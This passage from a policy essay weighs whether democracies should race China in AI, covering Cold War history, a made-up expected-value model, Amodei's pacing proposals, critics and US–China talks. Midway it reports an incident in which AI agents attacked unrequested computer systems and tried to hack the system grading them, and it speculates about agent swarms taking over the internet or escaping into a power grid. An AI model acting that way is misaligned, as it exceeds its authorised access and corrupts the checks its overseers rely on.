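The Cold War also gave American governments a reason to treat some of their citizens better. In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the legal historian Mary Dudziak argues that competition with the Soviet Union helped end legal segregation. Soviet newspapers publicised lynchings and segregated schools, and American diplomats reported that this was damaging the country's reputation in Asia and Africa. In 1952 the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against school segregation, partly because racial discrimination provided "grist for the Communist propaganda mills". The court did so in *Brown v. Board of Education* two years later.

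Foreign opinion also helped individuals. In 1958 Alabama was about to execute Jimmy Wilson, a Black man convicted of stealing less than two dollars. Letters of protest arrived from around the world, the secretary of state contacted the governor, and the governor spared Wilson's life.

Dudziak bases her case on diplomatic cables and court papers, so it is much better supported than most predictions about AI. But she also describes the limits of this kind of reform. The government mainly wanted to improve its image, so it favoured changes in the law over costlier action against poverty. It also punished Black Americans who criticised the country abroad, and the State Department took away the singer Paul Robeson's passport for eight years. Black Americans had to organise, sue and march before the government's embarrassment abroad could help them.

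Something similar could happen in an AI race if the United States had to compete for the trust of other countries. It could, for example, pass a strong privacy law to make American AI more attractive than Chinese AI. So far there is little sign of this, and the steep fall in the country's popularity abroad has not led to reforms at home. A government that expected a decisive lead would also have less need for anyone's approval.

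### What if the democracies lose?

Advocates can also reply that losing the race could itself end democracy. Germany's conquests in 1940 ended self-government in Norway and the Netherlands within weeks, however healthy their institutions were. Taiwan is the democracy most at risk today, and Beijing's treatment of Hong Kong suggests how it would govern Taiwan. Constitutions would not protect other countries if China gained AI that could disable their weapons.

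China's own statements and military exercises are good evidence of the danger to Taiwan. The prediction that China would use a lead in AI to end democracy in the United States is much more speculative, since Beijing has not claimed the right to govern Americans, and an advantage of a few months might not overcome American nuclear weapons. People who make this prediction assume, as Katzke and Futerman do, that superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power. Anyone who accepts that assumption about a Chinese government should also accept it about an American one.

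The reply is therefore a good reason to fear a Chinese lead, but it doesn't show that an American lead would be safe or that governments can forgo safeguards. Some safeguards would barely slow the race. Congress could bar any one person from commanding all of the military's AI, or require government AI to refuse illegal orders, without delaying the training of any model.

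## Is an imperfect democracy still the better leader, and does that justify racing?

Democracies have spied on their own residents, started wars and armed autocrats, and a race could weaken the checks that make them preferable. An advocate of a democratic lead can accept all this and still argue that China would be worse. That is a strong argument for preferring that a democracy lead in AI, but a much weaker one for racing to get there.

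### Is it whataboutism to bring up American abuses?

Whataboutism means answering a charge by pointing to the accuser's own faults instead of addressing it. When Americans criticised Soviet repression, Soviet officials often brought up lynching. China's UN mission likewise answered criticism by mentioning the slave trade. Lynching and the slave trade were real, but they have no bearing on whether China imprisons Uyghurs unjustly.

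Advocates of a democratic lead may suspect the same evasion when a critic mentions Iraq or the NSA. They are right if the critic concludes that China is no worse, because that conclusion needs evidence about China. But Iraq is relevant if the critic mentions it to show that premise 3 is false. Advocates want the world to trust democracies with power over foreigners, so how democracies have used such power in the past is evidence about their argument.

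Suppose a bank urges customers to leave a rival because the rival's managers steal, and the customers then discover thefts at the first bank too. Those thefts don't excuse the rival, but the customers need to know about both before they decide where to keep their money. The first bank would have little reason to object to their questions, since it gave theft as the reason to switch.

Most of the critics discussed so far attack a premise. Povolny, for example, was answering people who cited legal redress as a reason to prefer Western AI. Nathan Robinson directly compares the two countries' conduct abroad, so an advocate has to answer him with China's record.

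Advocates can commit the same fallacy. If an American objects that the FBI searches her messages without a warrant, replying that China does worse doesn't address her objection. The comparison is relevant only when she has to choose between an American and a Chinese lead.

### The best case for an imperfect leader

Democracies' conduct abroad counts heavily against the absolute claim that they are good. The claim that they would lead in AI better than China is comparative, so it could be true even if both would lead badly. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can usually decide by comparing their options. Knowing that the Mona Lisa is the ideal picture, he wrote, does not help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí.

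The most convincing version of the comparative claim assumes that governments will abuse their power. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that because bad and incompetent rulers are common, we should ask how to organise institutions so that such rulers do not do too much damage, rather than who should rule. He considered a government democratic if citizens could remove it without bloodshed. Someone who agrees with Popper can acknowledge the whole record of American abuses and still favour democratic leadership, since elections and courts exist to limit such abuses.

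Sen also provided some of the best evidence that democracies correct their mistakes. He observed that no major famine has happened in a functioning democracy with a free press, because journalists report hunger early and a government that ignores it risks losing the next election. In China's famine of 1959–61, tens of millions of people died while local officials reported false harvest figures and few dared to contradict them.

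However, Sen and Jean Drèze pointed out that democratic India did much worse than China in ordinary years. By their estimate, India's higher normal death rate meant more extra deaths every eight years than the entire Chinese famine caused. Democracies therefore seem better at correcting sudden, visible disasters than slow or hidden harm. This fits the history of secret surveillance, which courts and legislators took many years to limit. This pattern also suggests that a democracy would respond well to a spectacular AI accident, but less well to the gradual spread of automated surveillance.

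A second advantage of democracies is that they can remove their leaders. China's leaders reversed many of Mao Zedong's policies, but only after he died in 1976. In 2018 China abolished the term limit on its presidency, one of the few formal limits on how long Xi Jinping could stay in power. Americans have just voted against Trump's party in the midterm elections, and their constitution bars him from winning a third term. A bad president could do terrible damage with very powerful AI in four years, but much less than a bad ruler who kept it for life could do.

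A democracy also leaves more room for people to disagree about values, which is Aschenbrenner's main reason for preferring one. Most people in 1700 accepted beliefs about slavery or the place of women that their descendants rejected, and people today are probably wrong about some things. If a government built its own doctrine into the AI that teaches children and answers their questions, later generations might find it harder to notice such mistakes. China's rules already push chatbots towards government doctrine. The US government applies political tests only to the models it buys, so Americans can still use others.

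These advantages mainly protect residents. Foreigners benefit a little, since Kenyans tortured by British officials could eventually sue in London, while a Tibetan exile could not do the same in Beijing. But China has fought far fewer wars than the United States since 1979, which matters more to most foreigners than whether they can sue afterwards. The claim that an imperfect democracy is still the better leader is therefore strong for each country's own residents and less certain for everyone else. It also holds only as long as the democracy keeps its elections and courts.

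### Why "better leader" does not yet mean "race"

Even if the United States would be the better leader, racing raises the risk of an accident as well as the chance of an American lead. Nobody knows the true numbers, but an example with invented ones shows how these effects trade off.

- A world whose leader in AI respects rights is worth 1, and a world with a repressive leader is worth 0.
- Without a race, the democracy leads with probability 0.7, and the chance of a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI, is 0.10.
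- With a race, the democracy leads with probability 0.8, and the chance of a catastrophe is 0.15.
- The democracy respects rights with probability *q*, and the autocracy does so with probability 0.1.
- A catastrophe is worth *C*, whoever is ahead when it happens.

The expected value of each choice is then:

(chance of no catastrophe) × [(chance that the democracy leads × *q*) + (chance that the autocracy leads × 0.1)] + (chance of catastrophe × *C*)

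This example assumes that the democracy has a good record (*q* = 0.9) and that a catastrophe is exactly as bad as a repressive leader (*C* = 0). Racing then gives 0.85 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.629, which is better than the 0.90 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.594 from not racing. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Racing | Not racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
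| Good record: *q* = 0.9, *C* = 0 | 0.85 × 0.74 = 0.629 | 0.90 × 0.66 = 0.594 | Race |
| Poor record: *q* = 0.5, *C* = 0 | 0.85 × 0.42 = 0.357 | 0.90 × 0.38 = 0.342 | Race |
| Racing lowers *q* from 0.7 to 0.6, *C* = 0 | 0.85 × 0.50 = 0.425 | 0.90 × 0.52 = 0.468 | Do not race |
| Worse catastrophe: *q* = 0.7, *C* = −0.5 | 0.85 × 0.58 − 0.075 = 0.418 | 0.90 × 0.52 − 0.05 = 0.418 | Equal |

A democracy's past abuses do not by themselves refute the case for racing, at least with these numbers. When *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the advantage of racing shrinks from 0.035 to 0.015. Racing is the better choice as long as *q* is above 0.2, because even a bad democracy is then sufficiently better than the autocracy.

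Damage from the race itself matters much more. If secrecy and haste weaken the checks on the winner, as Katzke and Futerman fear, *q* falls in the outcome that the race makes more likely. In this example, a fall from 0.7 to about 0.66 would cancel the benefit of racing.

How bad a catastrophe would be can also decide the question. Racing is better only if *q* + *C* is above 0.2. When *C* is −0.5, the race is justified only if the probability that a democracy respects rights is above 0.7. When *C* is below −0.8, not even a perfect democracy could justify it. People will choose a very low value for *C* if they think human extinction would be far worse than a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and a value near 0 if they think the two would be about equally bad.

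These results assume that racing raises the democracy's chance of leading only from 0.7 to 0.8. If the chance without a race were 0.3 instead of 0.7, racing would be the better choice in all four rows. Advocates of a race therefore need to show both that the democracy would be the better leader and that racing would make it much more likely to lead.

### Lead, and tighten the controls

In *2028*, Anthropic writes that the present task is "largely to avoid squandering our advantage", mainly by tightening the controls on chips.

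This position depends heavily on democracies having a good record, because most of its benefit comes from who leads. In the invented example, raising the democracy's chance of leading by 0.1 is worth 0.08 if *q* is 0.9, but only 0.04 if *q* is 0.5, before allowing for catastrophes. The lead still has some value at the lower figure, but it justifies less risk and expense.

An American who cares only about American security could support the same policies without believing that the United States treats foreigners well. That position is consistent, but it gives people in Jakarta or Nairobi no reason to want an American lead.

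Some supporters of a lead reject any slowdown. After Amodei proposed one in September 2026, Leavy (2026), writing in the British magazine UnHerd, called it a gift to China. This objection would be serious if China could overtake the United States during a short delay, but Amodei's proposal ties the length of the delay to the size of the American lead.

### Lead at a slower pace

In January 2026, according to Semafor's summary of his essay, Amodei wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September he thought AI companies were moving too fast, and he gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI had been improving far more quickly since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked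 computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. The incident did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believes that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

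1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need help from governments, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

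Amodei sets a limit on the second step. Bauschard explains that Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the CCP. In May Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more, which may be too short for the year or two of research Amodei hopes for. He therefore needs either export controls to lengthen the lead or an agreement that China will slow down too.

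If the controls worked, Amodei's plan would be better than a race. Suppose the controls in the invented example gave the democracy the higher chance of leading, 0.8, at the lower risk of catastrophe, 0.10. That would be better than racing at every value of *q*, and better than the original alternative of not racing whenever *q* is above 0.1, the autocracy's own figure. So a slower lead can be worth having even if the democracy's record is poor. Amodei's proposed limits on domestic surveillance would also help, because they are meant to raise *q*.

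He followed the essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on November 30. He still considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he now wants a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Michael Parekh reports in a newsletter post (2026) that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic will wait only 14 days for now, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

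Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Amodei answers the objection about China only briefly. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also supports three bills to tighten chip controls. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with all this but doubts Anthropic's wider strategy, which the company calls a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that competitors copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and he considers even its best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

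A voluntary slowdown also leaves the companies in charge of it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down. Amodei's November proposals partly meet this objection, since a law would bind Anthropic too. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

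Bauschard makes a different criticism, asking what it would mean for China to lead. One country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A small advantage on a benchmark could disappear with the next release, but an ability to disable American weapons would matter a great deal. Amodei writes that Chinese projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard wants advocates of racing to name the specific capability they fear and explain why the other side could not counter it. This is reasonable, because a vaguely defined lead could justify almost any amount of racing.

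Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control, yet treating it as an obedient weapon when he writes about China. This is not quite fair, since in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects would run those safety risks too, and describes domination as what happens "even if they avoid" them. But Bauschard is right that the two dangers call for different responses, because an American lead might prevent Chinese domination but would not help make American AI obey Americans.

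Racing might also provoke the attack it is supposed to deter. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans at most mental tasks. In that case, a bigger American lead could make war more likely. Slowing down, as Amodei plans, reduces this danger, but his chip controls increase it again if they convince Beijing that it is about to lose permanently.

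### Reject the race because nobody would control the result

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of uncontrollable AI. In October 2024 he replied to Amodei's entente strategy with an essay subtitled "the AGI Entente Delusion". He argued that companies were closer to building artificial general intelligence than to knowing how to control it, so the first country to build it would lose control of it and gain nothing from being first. He called the competition between the United States and China a "suicide race" because everyone loses if either side finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

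He still recommended "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and that do particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease. He also thought that each government could impose safety standards on its own companies out of self-interest, since neither the American government nor the CCP wants to lose power to a machine. His proposal therefore requires less trust than a treaty in which each side gives up something it wants.

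Tegmark's argument hardly depends on how democracies behave. He said the entente strategy was mistaken regardless of a person's ethical or geopolitical preferences. In the invented example, racing is also the worse choice if it is dangerous enough. If racing raised the chance of catastrophe to 0.5, even a democracy certain to respect rights would score 0.41 by racing and 0.657 by not racing.

The disagreement between Tegmark and Amodei is therefore mostly about technology. Amodei writes that it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The failures he described in September show that companies cannot yet control their systems reliably. Companies may still learn to, but the failures make it riskier to assume that they will do so before superintelligence arrives.

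### Reject the race because it is partly a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has criticised talk of a race for years. In 2018 he and Stephen Cave warned that such talk could do harm even without a race, because it encourages each side to fear the other and cut corners. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued there was little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence. Its policies put more emphasis on applying AI in industry and public services.

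The Manhattan Project is an uncomfortable precedent for an AI race. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944 an Allied mission found that the Germans were nowhere near one. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. The United States went on to use the bombs on Japan. But the scientists could not have known in 1942 how little progress Germany would make. If a rival might be racing and the stakes are high enough, a government can have good reason to act before it is sure.

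The evidence about China has also become more mixed since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was working towards artificial superintelligence. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American frontier. But Wu was describing a company's ambition rather than a government programme, and American export controls limit how quickly Chinese companies could pursue superintelligence.

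If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, racing is a mistake even for a democracy with an excellent record, because it adds danger without much changing who leads. In the invented example, if the democracy would lead with probability 0.79 without a race and 0.80 with one, not racing is better at every value of *q*. His argument doesn't require a judgement about which country behaves better, but it does require good information about what China is doing, which outsiders often lack.

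### Negotiate

Governments could also slow down together. China and the United States held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. In September 2026 they held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump then hosted Xi for a summit in Washington, which ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

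The two sides did agree on some smaller steps, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026): to set up a channel for AI incidents, speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, and hold talks on AI in November. The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

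On November 10 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

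Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the countries should work together against the security risks of AI and ensure it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua (2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*). The agreement he described goes further than the statement by Xi and President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

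None of these steps slows the development of AI. The incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, for instance if an AI agent escaped its developers and broke into the other country's power grid. But the channel works only if the other country answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic. The promise about military decisions is also vague, because "involved" could mean anything from a careful review to a few seconds' glance, and human approval did not prevent the strike on the school in Minab.

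Export controls complicate the talks. Amodei welcomes the incident channel and wants Washington to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line" on controls. But analysts told CNA in November that fresh American limits on AI chips could strain the improved relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Controls might give China a reason to bargain, because the United States could offer to relax them, but they are less useful for this if Washington insists on keeping them whatever China does.

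Democracies do not need a good record to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union each considered the other's political system a danger to the world, yet they agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of their nuclear missiles while inspectors watched. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme after signing it. An AI agreement would likewise depend more on inspecting data centres than on either government's character.

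A country's record of keeping its promises does matter, though. Voters' power to replace a bad president is one of democracy's main advantages, but it also lets them elect one who abandons a good agreement. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal that his predecessor had made with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Chinese negotiators have reason to ask whether an American promise on AI would survive the next election. Congress could make such a promise harder to break by passing it into law, but it has shown little interest in doing so.
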